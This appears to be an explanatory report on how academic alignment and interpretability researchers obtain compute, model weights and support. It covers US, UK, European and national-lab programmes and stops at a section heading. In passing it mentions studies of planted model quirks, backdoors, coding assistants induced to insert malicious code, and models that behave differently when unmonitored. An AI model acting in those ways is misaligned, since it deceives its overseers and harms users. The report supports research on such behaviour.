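# Shared Research Infrastructure for Academic Alignment and Interpretability Work

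## What do alignment and interpretability researchers need that one university cannot supply?

Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers and users intend, and to detect when they do not. Interpretability research explains a model's behaviour from its internal computations. The two overlap considerably, since examining those computations is one way to find out whether a model has a hidden goal. Academic groups do much of this work, mostly on large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots. Few universities can train such a model, and many struggle even to run a big one. Their researchers therefore rely on computers, models and software that others pay for, and governments, laboratories, charities and companies have set up various ways to share them.

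A language model converts text into numbers and passes them through a stack of layers to produce a probability for every possible next word. Its weights are the learned numbers that define it, and anyone with a copy of them can run and alter the model. Activations are the numbers the model computes between layers while processing a particular input. Gradients measure how much an output would change if a given weight or activation changed slightly. In an intervention, a researcher changes activations or weights during a run to see how the output changes. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes an intervention on Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with eight billion weights. The researchers enter the words "The truth is the" and force three neurons in a middle layer to a high value at the last word. This reverses the meaning of the completion, so that the model produces,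 say, "lie" instead of "truth".

Alignment and interpretability researchers need four things. The first is computing time, which providers usually count in GPU hours. A GPU hour is one graphics processor (GPU) running for one hour. The second is model weights. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code. The third is data from inside the model, meaning activations and gradients. The fourth is software for accessing that data, and people to maintain the software.

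### What each level of access allows

Black-box access gives a researcher only the model's outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal data, and white-box access provides all the internals, which lets the researcher compute gradients and fine-tune the model (train it further on new examples).

*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) compares black-box and white-box methods on small language models trained to have harmless quirks, such as bringing up submarines whenever the conversation turns to war. Researchers call such models "model organisms", after the mice and fruit flies used in biology.

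Black-box access lets researchers measure a quirk they already suspect. For example, one altered model mentioned submarines in about 80% of its replies to military questions, against 21% for the original. Such access is much less useful to someone who does not know what to ask. When an investigator (itself a language model) saw only replies to unrelated prompts, its guesses about the quirk scored close to the bottom of a five-point scale for most of the models. The investigator did better with a tool that describes activations in words, identifying the quirk about 41% of the time on average, though the rate varied greatly between models. These figures come from comparing each model with its unaltered original, which an outsider studying a company's finished model seldom has.

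The experiments a group can run with grey-box access depend on which data the provider releases. If a service returns activations but doesn't let users change them, a group can train a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the activations whether, for instance, the model is processing a false statement. It cannot repeat the three-neuron experiment, because that requires changing activations while the model runs.

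White-box access permits that experiment, and fine-tuning too. It does not let researchers change how the developer trained the model, because finished weights come without the training data. For their most realistic test, Szablewski and colleagues wanted to rerun a late stage of training with the quirk inserted into less than 2.5% of about 378,000 examples. They could do so for OLMo because its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes its training data. For Google's Gemma, they had to apply the OLMo stage to the finished model. The models this procedure produced were often among the hardest to interpret, so a group that relied only on ordinary fine-tuning might have overestimated how well its tools work.

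*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists providing computing resources and giving outsiders access to models as separate open problems. A university with ample computing resources still cannot do white-box work on a model whose owner keeps the weights private. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues point out that commercial interfaces do not give scientists the activations and gradients they would need. Proposals for giving evaluators deeper access without handing over the weights are a separate topic.

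### How much memory a model takes

Before an experiment can start, the model's weights have to fit in the processors' memory. Developers commonly release weights as 16-bit numbers, which take two bytes each, so a model with eight billion weights takes 16 GB. Llama 3.1 405B, which Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues treated as the leading open-weight model of 2024, has 405 billion weights and takes 810 GB. A data-centre GPU such as the A100 or H100 typically holds 80 GB, so the weights alone need at least eleven GPUs.

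Fine-tuning all of a model's weights takes far more memory than storing them. A common recipe uses 16 bytes per parameter: two for the weight, two for its gradient and twelve for the optimiser, the part of the training program that calculates how far to move each weight.

| Parameters | Weights only | 80 GB GPUs needed | Full fine-tuning | 80 GB GPUs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2 GB | 1 | 16 GB | 1 |
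| 8 billion | 16 GB | 1 | 128 GB | 2 |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 2 | 1,120 GB | 14 |
| 405 billion | 810 GB | 11 | 6,480 GB | 81 |

These figures are minimums, because activations also take memory, and they take more with longer texts and larger batches. GPUs of this class tend to come eight to a machine, so a job that needs eleven usually takes two machines, with sixteen GPUs and a fast link between them. Rounding each weight to one byte shrinks the largest model to 405 GB, which fits in one machine, but the researcher is then studying a slightly different model, and whether that matters depends on the research question. Some forms of fine-tuning train only a small set of added weights and need much less memory than the table shows.

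### How much computing time a study takes

Few papers report their computing use in a form that can be totaled. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) checked 240 language-processing papers that named their GPUs and found that only 92 gave any indication of how much they had used them, such as running times or numbers of runs.

The model-organism study is an exception. Szablewski and colleagues report using about 192 GPU-hours on H100s and 62 on older A100s, all on rented machines. Each of the largest runs, which repeated a stage of OLMo's training, took about four hours on four H100s, while an ordinary fine-tune took about half an hour on one A100. With this compute, the group made 61 altered models and 96 more that learned their quirks from other models' outputs. Four GPUs running continuously would complete the 254 GPU-hours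 in under three days.

The study cost less because every model in it had roughly a billion parameters. The group concedes that such models are probably too small to show more sophisticated behaviours. These may well include the behaviours that motivate this research, such as deception. Even at this scale, the group skipped some tests and repetitions because it lacked computing power.

Larger projects quickly exceed this range. In *$100K or 100 Days*, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) used short benchmark runs to estimate how long academics would need to train well-known models from scratch. Training Pythia-6.9B, a research model with 6.9 billion parameters, would take 32 days on eight H100s, or about 6,100 GPU hours. Keeping Llama 3.1 405B loaded on eleven GPUs for one day would use 264 GPU hours, more than the entire model-organism study, even if no one ran an experiment.

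### What academics have to work with

The most direct evidence is a survey from April 2024, in which Khandelwal and colleagues questioned 50 researchers at 35 institutions, recruited through word of mouth, Twitter and academic Slack channels. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. About 85% had no budget for cloud computing, and 41% said their institution's cluster could not spread one job over several machines, which rules out a 405-billion-parameter model at two bytes per weight, however many GPUs the cluster has. One respondent reported waiting two or three days for a GPU, and another said queues grew much longer before deadlines. Access varied widely. A professor at an American liberal arts college had four gaming-class GPUs in a desktop computer, while a Swiss respondent was awaiting a national pool that turned out to have 10,000 H100s. The survey is more than two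 years old and its 50 volunteers cannot represent the whole profession, but Allen and Taufer still relied on its figures in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research* (November 2026).

Chen and colleagues provide larger and more recent but less direct evidence. They extracted the GPUs named in 13,921 papers from three leading language-processing conferences between 2020 and 2025. Among the 2025 papers that gave a number, 36% used one or two GPUs, just over half used three to eight, and 12% used nine or more. Eight 80 GB cards hold 640 GB, so nearly nine in ten of these papers describe hardware too small for the 810 GB model. GPU memory did increase, from about 16 GB for the median paper's best GPU in 2020 to nearly 48 GB in 2025. However, about half of the 2025 papers gave no usable number, and a group may have had access to more hardware than it used for one paper.

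Estimates of industry's lead depend on the measure used. In the conference papers that Chen and colleagues examined, those with industry participation reported hardware about 85% more powerful than the rest, after adjustment for year, topic and venue. Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024), in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, had found a factor of five across 2,333 papers from NeurIPS 2021, a large machine-learning conference. The two results probably conflict less than they seem to, because the factor of five appears to compare plain averages, which a few very large set-ups can raise, whereas the 85% comes from a logarithmic scale, which reduces the effect of such outliers. Neither figure covers the training runs that companies never write up for a conference. For those, the best indicator may be who produces the models. According to Besiroglu and colleagues, academic labs made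 around 65% of the notable models in the top quarter by compute in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. Allen and Taufer report that industry produced nearly 90% of notable models in 2024, and that the research group Epoch AI identified none from academia.

*An Empirical Analysis of High-Performance Computing Education in Germany* (2026) lists local clusters at 55 of 64 German universities. Of the 87 academic clusters it counts, 14 rank among the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, and five of those are built around GPUs. Researchers cannot always use their own university's clusters, because ten of the clusters serve only particular research groups and twelve generally require a peer-reviewed proposal.

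Universities are also short of people with the right skills. Running a large cluster takes specialized, dedicated staff, as Besiroglu and colleagues note, while doctoral students in machine learning tend to work alone or in small teams. A group that obtains sixteen GPUs must still split the model across them and make its experiment code work with the split. Skill with the software can shorten training more than doubling the number of GPUs would. In benchmarks by Khandelwal and colleagues, training the one-billion-parameter Pythia model on four A100s would take 41 days with default settings and 18 days with the best combination of settings they found.

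### Which models interpretability researchers studied

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues examined whether these limits change what people study, using literature up to 2024. They started with the 411 works cited in one survey of interpretability research. They excluded surveys, papers without experiments, papers that covered only closed or custom models, and anything from before 2019, which left 184. For each paper, they recorded the largest model and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test on which guessing earns 25%. Of the papers since February 2023, 60.6% worked with models that scored under 40%, even after developers had released much more capable open-weight models. The median publicly released model was 2.7 times as large as the median studied model in 2019–2020, and 10.3 times as large in 2024.

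The survey's count stops in 2024, and 40% on MMLU is no longer a useful dividing line because models with a few billion parameters can exceed it. The survey does show that interpretability papers studied much weaker models than the open ones available at the time, but it doesn't show why. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suspect engineering and infrastructure barriers, which fits the hardware figures, though they were also presenting a service meant to remove such barriers. Researchers also have good reasons to choose small models, since experiments are quick to rerun, earlier papers have already studied the same models, and a few, such as OLMo, come with open training data. The survey drew every paper from a single reference list, and the team had to estimate MMLU scores for some older models from models of similar size. The hardware count by Chen and colleagues is newer, but it covers language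 research in general and doesn't record which models' internals researchers examined.

### Do AI research agents raise the demand?

AI systems that write code and run experiments could reduce demand for computing by wasting fewer GPU hours on badly tuned jobs, or increase it by producing more ideas to test. In a chemistry department, the extra ideas would wait for bench time, but an interpretability test is mostly a GPU run, so more ideas should mean a longer queue for GPUs. This is a guess that someone should test by measuring demand.

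The model-organism study gives a more concrete hint, because it used language models as investigators and graders. One of its methods was steering, in which researchers add a chosen set of numbers to a model's activations and compare the resulting text with its normal output. Szablewski and colleagues describe a procedure in which a single steering test of one model involved 3,840 generated texts, 80 calls to an investigator and 240 calls to a grader. The investigators and graders ran on commercial services, so the 254 GPU hours do not include them. Automated research can therefore add a bill for other companies' models that a grant of GPU time does not cover.

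### The arrangements on offer

One project may need several suppliers in turn. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), the report of a workshop for the US National Science Foundation, describes researchers who test a method on a personal workstation with one 48 GB GPU and then move to shared machines with eight A100s. Others begin with a commercial interface and later redo the work on open models to make their results reproducible.

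National research resources pool publicly funded computers and grant each project an allocation of computing time, usually after a competitive application. National laboratories run their supercomputers as user facilities, which outside scientists can use through reviewed proposals. In a core facility or consortium, one or more universities buy equipment, hire specialists to run it and often charge the groups that use it. Cloud credits are prepaid use of a commercial provider's computers or models, which a company or funder gives instead of money. A shared inference service, such as the National Deep Inference Fabric that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues built, keeps a large model loaded and runs many researchers' experiments on it remotely. Open-model projects publish weights for anyone to download, and the most thorough also publish the training data and code. Company access programmes let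 selected outsiders study proprietary models on terms the company sets.

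## How do national research resources share out computing time?

National research resources give successful applicants free computing time, but no money for salaries or other expenses. Some also offer cloud services, models and software that companies donate. The United States runs the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), and the United Kingdom runs the AI Research Resource (AIRR). NAIRR accepts requests of any size year-round and lists interpretability among its goals. The UK has the more powerful machine, but its mid-2026 call for applications favoured AI for science and set a minimum allocation far larger than a small interpretability study needs.

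### What NAIRR consists of

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) launched NAIRR as a pilot in January 2024 without building a computing centre for it. Federal agencies offered time on machines they already paid for, while companies and charities contributed cloud computing, access to models, software and training. By April 2025 the pilot had 14 agencies and 26 outside partners, according to *Overview of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure* (Antypas, 2025). Government-supported resources served 266 projects and industry-supported ones served 172, and some projects used both.

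NSF announced that Voltage Park, a cloud company, would donate one million GPU hours on H100s, equivalent to running 114 of those processors continuously for a year. But donors can stop giving. In January 2026, *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) listed the cloud offers from Amazon, Google and Nvidia as "on pause", while those from Microsoft, IBM and Voltage Park remained open. OpenAI and Anthropic were offering use of their models, which could cover the cost of automated investigators and graders.

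In 2024 CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, estimated that the NAIRR pilot's computers had the combined power of about 5,000 H100s. The Summit supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory supplied 87.5% of that, and the laboratory expected to shut it down in October 2024. The other machines together equalled roughly 625 H100s. NAIRR projects also had only part of each machine's time, about 3.3 million GPU or node hours in all. (A node is one computer within a cluster and often holds several GPUs.) CSET judged that time enough to train GPT-3.5 once, but too little to train GPT-4.

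Newer hardware has since filled much of the gap. The federally supported systems that Dahan and colleagues list include 1,360 H100-generation processors, with 608 in the Vista machine in Texas and 456 in DeltaAI in Illinois. NAIRR shares some of these computers with ACCESS, an older NSF programme that also allocates time on them.

### How a request becomes an allocation

Applicants and everyone else who will use the resource must work through an eligible organisation in the United States. US citizenship matters only for a few machines. According to NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*, eligible organisations include universities, non-profits, government agencies, and startups and small businesses that hold federal grants. Including non-profits helps alignment research, some of which takes place outside universities. The project must involve AI, and the team must make its results openly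 available and use its allocation within 12 months.

There are four types of request. Most research uses the standard research request, which has no defined upper limit, and teachers use a separate request for courses. A start-up request gives a team up to three months on one resource to set up its software and measure how much computing its experiments need. "Deep partnerships" pair selected projects with a company that wants to collaborate closely, on terms that vary by company.

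For a standard research request, the steps run as follows:

1. The team submits a proposal of at most three pages. About one page covers the scientific goal and another the computing estimate. The rest describes the help the team needs and its experience.
2. At least two reviewers assess it, in rounds that take place about once a month. They consider the fit with NAIRR's focus areas, the feasibility of the method, the team's readiness, its need for the resource and whether the estimate adds up.
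3. A committee with members from every resource provider matches the successful proposals to machines. It may cut the amount or choose a different machine.
4. The team hears the result within three months of applying, and then needs one to three weeks to get set up.

Company staff therefore sit on the committee that sees the proposals. A team that wants only government-funded resources can ask to keep its proposal hidden from the non-government partners.

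A start-up request takes only an online form and an optional one-page document, and reviewers respond within two weeks. The model-organism study's 254 GPU hours would probably qualify, although NSF caps start-up allocations and a three-month limit leaves little time for follow-up experiments.

Many applicants go wrong in the computing estimate. Michael and Middelkoop (2025), in *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, give sample estimates with comments. In one that they rate excellent, the team has measured 500 GPU hours per training run on an A100. It plans 200 runs, split between A100s and a different type of accelerator that evidently needs half the time, so it requests 50,000 GPU hours and 25,000 accelerator hours. In a weaker sample, the applicants request 18,000 node hours on machines with four A100s each, or 72,000 GPU hours. They mention earlier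 experiments that took 1,000 to 2,000 GPU hours but never explain how many of these the new project needs. Another sample, also rated excellent, is a request for $16,000 to use an OpenAI model. Its monthly total is wrong by $40, so reviewers presumably care more about being able to follow the steps than about exact arithmetic.

A study like the model-organism one could easily produce this kind of estimate because it consisted of many similar training runs of known length. The GPU hours for exploratory interpretability work are harder to estimate in advance, because a researcher may find something odd in a model's activations and change plans that afternoon. NSF seems to have met the same problem in other fields. Antypas notes, among other lessons from the pilot's first year, that access "may need to be faster and more interactive" and that the largest projects may need consortia.

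The rules also favour groups that already have some resources. NAIRR Pilot expects applicants to have research funding from elsewhere, and Michael and Middelkoop warn that reviewers may turn down a team that has no experience at a similar scale. Newcomers can get that experience through start-up requests or through ACCESS, which does not require an existing grant. Allen and Taufer say that ACCESS approves small first requests quickly and has served more than 2,000 institutions. Its current NSF award ends in 2027, however, and they ask whether researchers at poorer institutions will know how to use whatever follows.

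### Growth, and what the operations centre pays for

The pilot made its first 35 awards in spring 2024. By April 2025 NSF had received more than 600 requests and approved 350 projects. By September 2026 NAIRR had supported about 900 research teams and educators in all 50 states. That figure is not strictly comparable with the 350 projects, because it counts teams and educators, including people who used NAIRR only for teaching. NSF reported "over 800 research projects" in its September 2026 announcement. By either count, the programme more than doubled in about a year and a half.

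NSF originally planned to end the NAIRR pilot in January 2026 (Government Executive, 2026), but is now making the resource permanent. In September 2026 it awarded $35 million over five years to the San Diego Supercomputer Center to run a NAIRR Operations Center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The center's job is to run a single web portal, coordinate the agencies and companies that supply resources, connect datasets and models, and train and support users (Bruch, 2026, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*).

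Under the terms set by NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), the centre may not spend the award on acquiring or operating the computers that researchers use, on research projects, or on competitions to select new resources. At $7 million a year, the centre should make existing capacity easier to find and use, but the number of GPU hours will still depend on what agencies fund separately and what companies donate. The largest planned addition is NSF's Leadership-Class Computing Facility in Texas, which will serve all of science and engineering. Antypas estimates its cost at about $457 million and expects it to start operating in fiscal 2027.

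Some accounts put NAIRR's own budget at $400 million for fiscal 2026, which is hard to reconcile with NSF's figures. The NSF office that oversees NAIRR spent $249 million on all its programmes in fiscal 2025, excluding construction of the Texas facility (NSF, 2026). NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) requests $655 million for all AI work, including research grants and education, and $400 million would be 61% of that. The $400 million might include other agencies' spending or the estimated value of company gifts, but without a breakdown it should count as unconfirmed.

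NAIRR's legal basis is also weak. The pilot began under an executive order by President Biden that President Trump revoked, although an NSF spokesman told FedScoop that the pilot was still operating. The CREATE AI Act would establish NAIRR by law. The House Science Committee approved it 29 to 0 in June 2026, but it still needed votes in the full House and the Senate. A Senate version went to the Commerce Committee on April 29, 2026. According to BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, this version would let NAIRR charge for access while keeping a free tier.

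Support for the bill itself appears broad. Its House sponsor, Jay Obernolte, argues that without such a resource, advanced AI research might happen only "behind closed doors" at large companies. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) adds that Obernolte is leading a wider draft bill that would combine NAIRR with rules for frontier models and preemption of many state AI laws. Combining them could slow NAIRR, since preemption is far more contentious than computing time for universities.

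### How much of NAIRR's time goes to safety and interpretability?

NAIRR's stated priorities have changed. MeriTalk's *NSF, DoE Award 35 Projects First-Round Access to NAIRR Pilot* reports that the first call invited projects on "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI". The broader call that opened in May 2024 listed AI safety alongside fields such as cancer treatment, agriculture and manufacturing, according to Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program*. By September 2025, the research focus areas no longer named safety, but the first combined AI methods for scientific discovery with improvements in "AI interpretability, security and trust". NSF also made interpretability, security and trust one of NAIRR's four overall goals.

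The change probably helps interpretability researchers, because the list now names their field. An alignment group, such as one studying whether models behave differently when their input suggests that nobody is monitoring them, would have to present its work as research on security or trust, which should not be difficult. NAIRR also considers projects outside its focus areas, but only after those that fit.

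The published data do not support an estimate of how many GPU hours this work has received. Antypas charts allocations by scientific category but gives no figures from which to calculate a share for safety or interpretability. NAIRR's public project list is more promising because it includes each project's title, abstract and allocated resources. Calculating a share from it would mean classifying several hundred abstracts and converting GPU hours, node hours, cloud credits and model tokens into a common unit. Many projects would be borderline, such as one at the University of Utah on whether compressed language models stay accurate and trustworthy, which could count as safety research or as ordinary engineering.

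Individual awards show that such work does receive computing time. Antypas's examples include a University of Washington project on removing backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes five projects, two of which are relevant here. In one, researchers at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette tested whether an attacker could make AI coding assistants insert malicious code. The other is the National Deep Inference Fabric, the shared inference service for interpretability research, which uses NAIRR resources and the DeltaAI machine. NSF chose the five projects to illustrate the programme's range, so they don't indicate what share of computing hours such work receives. Counting projects could also understate the support for interpretability research, because one allocation to a shared service can support many groups that never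 apply to NAIRR themselves.

### The UK's machines and routes

Most of the UK resource's capacity is in two supercomputers. *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*, the government's guide for applicants, describes Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol, with 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, and Dawn at the University of Cambridge, with 1,024 Intel GPUs. Isambard-AI has four times as many H100-generation processors as all federally supported systems on NAIRR's January 2026 list. Dawn is less convenient for many groups because most researchers write their code for Nvidia's processors and may have to adapt it to run on Intel's. The government has committed an extra £1 billion to expand the UK resource at least twentyfold by 2030.

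In the summer of 2026, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the UK's main public research funder, offered up to 8 million GPU hours on Isambard-AI through its *AI open access call* (2026). That is about a sixth of what Isambard-AI could deliver in a year of continuous running. Each project could request between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU hours, for use over six or twelve months. The call could therefore have supported 160 projects if each received the minimum, but only five if each received the maximum.

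The minimum is about 200 times what the model-organism study used. It is more reasonable for work on very large models, since it would keep Llama 3.1 405B loaded for a little over six months. The call therefore suited a group that wanted to study a model of that size continuously. A group that wanted to try ten ideas on small models would have needed too little computing time to qualify.

| Route | Open to | GPU hours | Period of use | Multiple of the 254-hour study |
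|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Researchers in universities, companies and other organisations | Up to 10,000 | 3 months | Up to 39 |
| Rapid Access | Small and medium-sized companies | Up to 20,000 | 3 months | Up to 79 |
| Innovator (closed January 2026) | Universities, companies and other organisations | 50,000 to 150,000 | 6 months | 197 to 591 |
| Open access call (closed July 2026) | Universities, companies and public bodies | 50,000 to 1.4 million | 6 or 12 months | 197 to 5,512 |

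Gateway is the obvious choice for a small academic study. It has no closing date, accepts fundamental research and has no list of preferred subjects. But UKRI designed it for first-time users and for testing code before a larger application, so a group might not be able to use it for one study after another. It is also of limited use for work on the largest models, since 10,000 GPU hours would keep the 405-billion-parameter model loaded for only 38 days.

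None of these routes was open to academics who needed between 10,000 and 50,000 GPU hours. Quite a few serious interpretability projects could fall in that gap, such as repeating a stage of training many times on a model with several billion parameters. Groups could have applied together to reach the higher minimum. The call asked for collaboration across disciplines and institutions, and a dozen teams that needed 5,000 GPU hours each would have qualified. But they would have had to agree on a single proposal and name one leader, who in an academic project had to be a lecturer or more senior.

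### Did alignment research qualify?

UKRI's priority areas were AI for scientific discovery, engineering biology, fusion energy, materials science, medical research and quantum technology. Alignment, safety and interpretability were not listed. The closest fit was AI for scientific discovery, which UKRI defined to include the "development of novel algorithms and software tools". A team building a new interpretability method could reasonably have applied under that heading, with a stronger case if it planned to examine a model that scientists use, such as one that predicts protein structures. A team testing whether chatbots deceive their users would have had a weaker case.

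The UKRI call did not exclude alignment work, but it put such work at a disadvantage because fit with the priority areas was part of the first assessment criterion. Applicants also had to show that they had used GPUs before and explain why their research could not progress without more. UKRI's guidance does not show whether any alignment project applied or was awarded computing time. NAIRR's rules, as written, are more favourable because interpretability researchers can point to a focus area that names their subject.

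UKRI sets quotas on how fast projects use their computing time, which makes it harder to save hours for a burst of experiments before a conference deadline. It can also pause a project's access for urgent national needs, although it promises as much notice as possible and help with rescheduling.

### How the allocation lottery works

UKRI had the open-call applicants review each other's proposals instead of using a standing panel, a method known as distributed peer review. Each applicant received up to five proposals to score, and UKRI automatically rejected the proposal of anyone who failed to return their reviews on time. To remove the temptation to mark down rivals, it divided applicants into pools so that nobody's scores could affect the ranking of their own proposal.

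After the reviews, UKRI placed the proposals in three tiers. Top-tier proposals had first claim on the GPU hours. If they requested more than the budget, UKRI could choose among them at random. If hours remained, it could draw from the middle tier until the budget ran out. The bottom tier got nothing. Each review pool had its own share of the 8 million GPU hours, and officials at UKRI and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade made the final decision.

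An applicant's chances depend on how much time the top tier requests. Suppose a pool has 1 million GPU hours and its top-tier proposals request 700,000, which leaves 300,000. If twelve middle-tier proposals request 50,000 each, six can be funded, so each has a 50% chance. If the top tier instead requests 1.5 million, the draw takes place within that tier and the middle tier gets nothing. The call's guidance has no rule for a draw that picks a proposal larger than the remaining pool, such as a request for 400,000 GPU hours when only 300,000 are left. UKRI might skip the proposal or offer less.

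The usual argument for a partial lottery is that reviewers can identify very strong and very weak proposals but cannot reliably rank those in between. That seems plausible here. If every applicant reviews at most five proposals, the average proposal gets at most five reviews, and one slightly harsher reviewer could move it several places. Drawing lots among the middle proposals stops such small differences from deciding who wins. It also creates similar groups of winners and losers, so someone could compare their later work to find out what difference the computing time made.

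For an alignment project, the choice of reviewers may have mattered more than the draw. Most of its reviewers would probably have been other applicants working on materials, medicine or fusion, who had little reason to know which interpretability problems are important. An unfamiliar but competent proposal could easily have ended up in the middle tier, where it would at least have had the same chance as a fusion proposal of the same size.

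### Europe and Canada

EuroHPC, the joint supercomputing body of the European Union and other participating countries, also runs calls specifically for AI. As of 2025 it had separate routes for companies, through its "AI Factories", and for scientific users. The scientific calls covered AI methods and large models as research subjects, which should make it easier for an interpretability project to qualify than under the UK's list of sciences. Applicants must be based in a participating country. In Canada, the Digital Research Alliance lets eligible faculty members and their groups use a modest amount of computing without entering a competition, whatever their subject, and holds an annual competition for larger allocations. The non-competitive access suits small exploratory studies better than the UK's open call does. However, jobs without a competitive allocation may wait longer in the queue,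 a group that outgrows the basic service may wait months for the next competition, and an independent safety organisation needs an eligible academic to sponsor its access.

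## What do national laboratories offer academic groups?

The US Department of Energy has 17 national laboratories, which work on energy, basic science and nuclear weapons. Some of them let outside scientists use their supercomputers free of charge, with help from permanent staff. The largest machines are far beyond NAIRR's scale. One physics team has run a simulation on 60,000 GPUs at once on Aurora, at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. But none of the 2026 awards from the laboratories' main open competition went to a project primarily about AI safety or interpretability.

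### The user-facility model

A user facility can be an X-ray source, a nanoscience centre or a supercomputer. The DOE Office of Science requires each of its facilities to accept users "without regard to nationality or institutional affiliation" and to choose proposals on merit. Users who intend to publish their results pay no fee, while those who want to keep them confidential pay the full cost.

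The paperwork is fairly light. At the Molecular Foundry, a nanoscience facility in California, the user's institution signs an agreement before work begins, and the user can then publish everything. The facility charges only when a project needs much more staff time or money than usual. Its parent, Berkeley Lab, lets its scientists join research that users will publish, but they stay out of confidential projects, where users may own their inventions.

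Most academic alignment groups want to publish, so they would normally pay nothing. A group that found a way around a model's safeguards might want to delay publication until the developer fixed the problem. A short delay should be acceptable, because the fee depends on whether the group intends to publish, but it would be best to confirm this before the work starts.

### Who received time in 2026

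The main route to the largest machines is INCITE (Innovative and Novel Computational Impact on Theory and Experiment). For 2026 it awarded 60% of the available time on Argonne's Aurora and smaller Polaris machines and on Frontier at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Anyone in the world may apply. Expert panels, one for each discipline, review the proposals over four months, and each computing centre checks whether the team's software is ready for its machine. A committee then makes the final choice.

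According to INCITE (2025), 75 of the 143 teams that applied for 2026 succeeded. Applicants requested more than 141 million node hours, and the allocations in the published project summaries total about 69 million. INCITE reserves 10% of its time for researchers within ten years of their doctorate, who won 14 of the awards.

Universities do well in this competition. About 45 of the 75 lead investigators work at universities or similar institutes, six of them outside the United States, and 24 work at the department's own laboratories. The subjects are mostly physics, chemistry, materials, biology and engineering. At least nine projects build or adapt a large AI model, but in the summaries that INCITE (2026) published, these models are tools for other sciences. The four closest to alignment or interpretability are still some way off:

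| Project | Node hours | Connection to alignment or interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| AuroraGPT, language models for science | 3,000,000 on Aurora, 75,000 on Polaris | Trains models with 8 billion to 400 billion or more parameters and tunes some into "aligned" chat models |
| Medical models for US veterans | 700,000 on Frontier, 100,000 on Aurora | Includes methods for explaining the model's behaviour to doctors |
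| "Mechanistic" language model for biology | 750,000 on Frontier | The mechanisms are those of cells, and the team does not propose to study the model's own |
| "Trustworthy" turbulence model | 650,000 on Frontier | Aims for a model of fluid flow that works across many applications |

Laboratory scientists lead all four. AuroraGPT has the largest award in the round. Its time on Aurora, which has six GPUs per node, comes to 18 million GPU hours. That is more than twice what UKRI offered in its whole open access call, although the processors differ.

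INCITE does not publish rejected proposals, so reviewers may have turned down safety projects or never seen one. The size of the awards probably explains much of the absence. The smallest, for a study of bubbles in turbulent liquids, was 64,000 node hours on Polaris. With four GPUs per node, that is 256,000 GPU hours, about a thousand times what the model-organism study used. An interpretability team would need a very different kind of project to justify such a request. It might repeat the model-organism study on models with hundreds of billions of parameters, or train a series of open models for many groups to examine.

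According to insideHPC's *ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge Issues 2026 Call for Proposals* (2025), groups can also apply to that programme, which is separate from INCITE and allocates another 10% to 30% of the time on the same three machines and on Perlmutter, a system at Berkeley Lab. The computing centres' directors also award some time themselves, often for preparatory runs, and a small group would probably do best to start there.

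### What makes the machines awkward to use

The hardware is a problem for many groups. OLCF's *INCITE 2027 Call for Proposals* (2026) invites requests for time on Aurora, which has Intel GPUs, and Frontier, which has AMD GPUs. Groups with code for Nvidia GPUs would have to adapt it, as they would for Dawn in the UK, and test it before they could show that it was ready. The call was open in April 2026 for time that starts in January 2027, so a team has to know several months ahead what it wants to run.

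These machines also run jobs in batches. A researcher submits a job, waits in a queue and collects the results later, which works poorly when each experiment depends on the result of the last. Both centres favour jobs that use a large part of the machine, but a typical interpretability job needs only a few GPUs.

Despite the open-door rule, the department requires its laboratories to vet foreign nationals before giving them access, even for unclassified work, and the checks can delay or exclude people from some countries. Machine-learning groups often include doctoral students from China or Iran, so a professor should find out who can get an account before planning a project that depends on one of these machines.

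### What a laboratory adds to computing time

National laboratories offer academic groups specialist staff as well as GPU hours. A grant of hours expires, usually within a year, but a laboratory can keep the same specialists for decades, and they often do a good deal of the work. A fusion team led from the University of California, Irvine, credits INCITE's liaison staff and engineers from AMD and Intel with helping its code run efficiently on both Frontier and Aurora. In other projects, laboratory scientists are named investigators alongside the academics. This help could be worth more to an interpretability group than extra hours, because few universities have anyone who can split a very large model across many machines.

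Such teams need steady funding. Taufer, Mihalcea and colleagues (2025), in *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure*, warn that buying chips once, without continuing money for new hardware and support staff, leaves a resource that is "plentiful but obsolete". The laboratories have an advantage because the department already pays for their staff and buildings.

Laboratories can also hold data that its owners would not send to dozens of campuses. The medical project in the table uses more than 20 years of health records from millions of veterans, under a partnership between the Department of Energy and the Department of Veterans Affairs. The team has trained models with 1.6 billion and 13.6 billion parameters entirely on those records and plans one with 100 billion. Alignment researchers could use a similar arrangement for data such as private chatbot conversations or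 records of dangerous model behaviour, though no laboratory appears to offer one yet.

### OpenAI's model at Los Alamos

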